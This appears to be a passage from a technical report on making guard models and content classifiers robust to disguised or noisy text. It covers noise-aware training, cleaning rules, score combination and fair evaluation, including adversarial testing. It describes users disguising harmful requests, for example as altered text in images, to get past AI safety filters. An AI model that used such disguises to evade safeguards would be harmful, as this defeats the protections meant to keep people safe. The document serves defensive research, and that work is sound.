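For scanned archives, noise-aware training is a good starting point because it adds no work per page. A strong corrector could process only badly damaged pages and those with scores near the threshold. If these made up 5% of a 10-million-page archive, the corrector would process 500,000 pages. A keyword stage like the one in *Deep Ignorance* could search both the original text and a version corrected with little compute, since an extra match only sends the document on to the classifier. Developers should keep the original text so they can undo bad corrections.

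Platforms face disguises that change quickly, which favours using fast cleaning rules alongside noise-aware training. Bitton and colleagues point out that an engineer can add and test a rule without collecting data or retraining and re-releasing the classifier. The rules should cover changes that the cleaner can reliably reverse. General spelling correction is a poor choice for platforms with many romanised or dialect posts. Acting on the higher score makes more sense for credible threats than for mild insults, where the extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit.

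Guard models have little time for each request, so teaching them to restore text during training looks promising. Simple cleaning rules are also fast enough for many systems. For the most dangerous topics, a developer could use the higher of the two scores and send doubtful requests to a larger guard. Sending such requests to a less capable assistant, as Anthropic did with biology questions, makes false alarms less disruptive, so a low threshold is easier to accept. Limiting repeated attempts also matters, since a user may need only one disguise to get through.

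### How to compare the designs fairly

A fair test needs both harmful and harmless texts, each in clean and noisy versions. The KOTOX dataset of Lee and colleagues has this structure. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for harmful requests to models that read images. In one test, the harmful requests were pictures of altered text and the harmless ones were ordinary images with questions, so the detector could have told the two apart by the alteration alone. Its developers therefore built another set, in which they turned harmless questions into pictures of text and altered them in the same way.

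The comparison should include a standard classifier and a noise-trained one, each with and without the corrector, as well as the higher-score design. All should use the same base model and the same number of training examples. In the test on Chinese messages, the extra disguised examples increased the training set from 30,000 to 50,000, so some of the gain may have come from having more data. Researchers should also train each version several times, because the runs of the AI-text detector differed so much.

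Some kinds of noise should appear only in the final test, as three alterations did in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, and neither the training examples nor the cleaning rules should cover them. Ideally, an outside organiser would keep the test labels secret, as RAID's organisers do.

Researchers should choose thresholds on separate clean text before running the noisy test. They should report the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate at those thresholds, then report both again after resetting the thresholds so that every design has the same FPR on noisy text. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 harmless texts for each kind of noise. Researchers should also report referrals separately from blocks and include the delay under realistic traffic.

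For filters that face adversaries, skilled testers should also attack every design, with the same knowledge of how each one works and the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a cleaner could score best just because nobody had tried to fool it.
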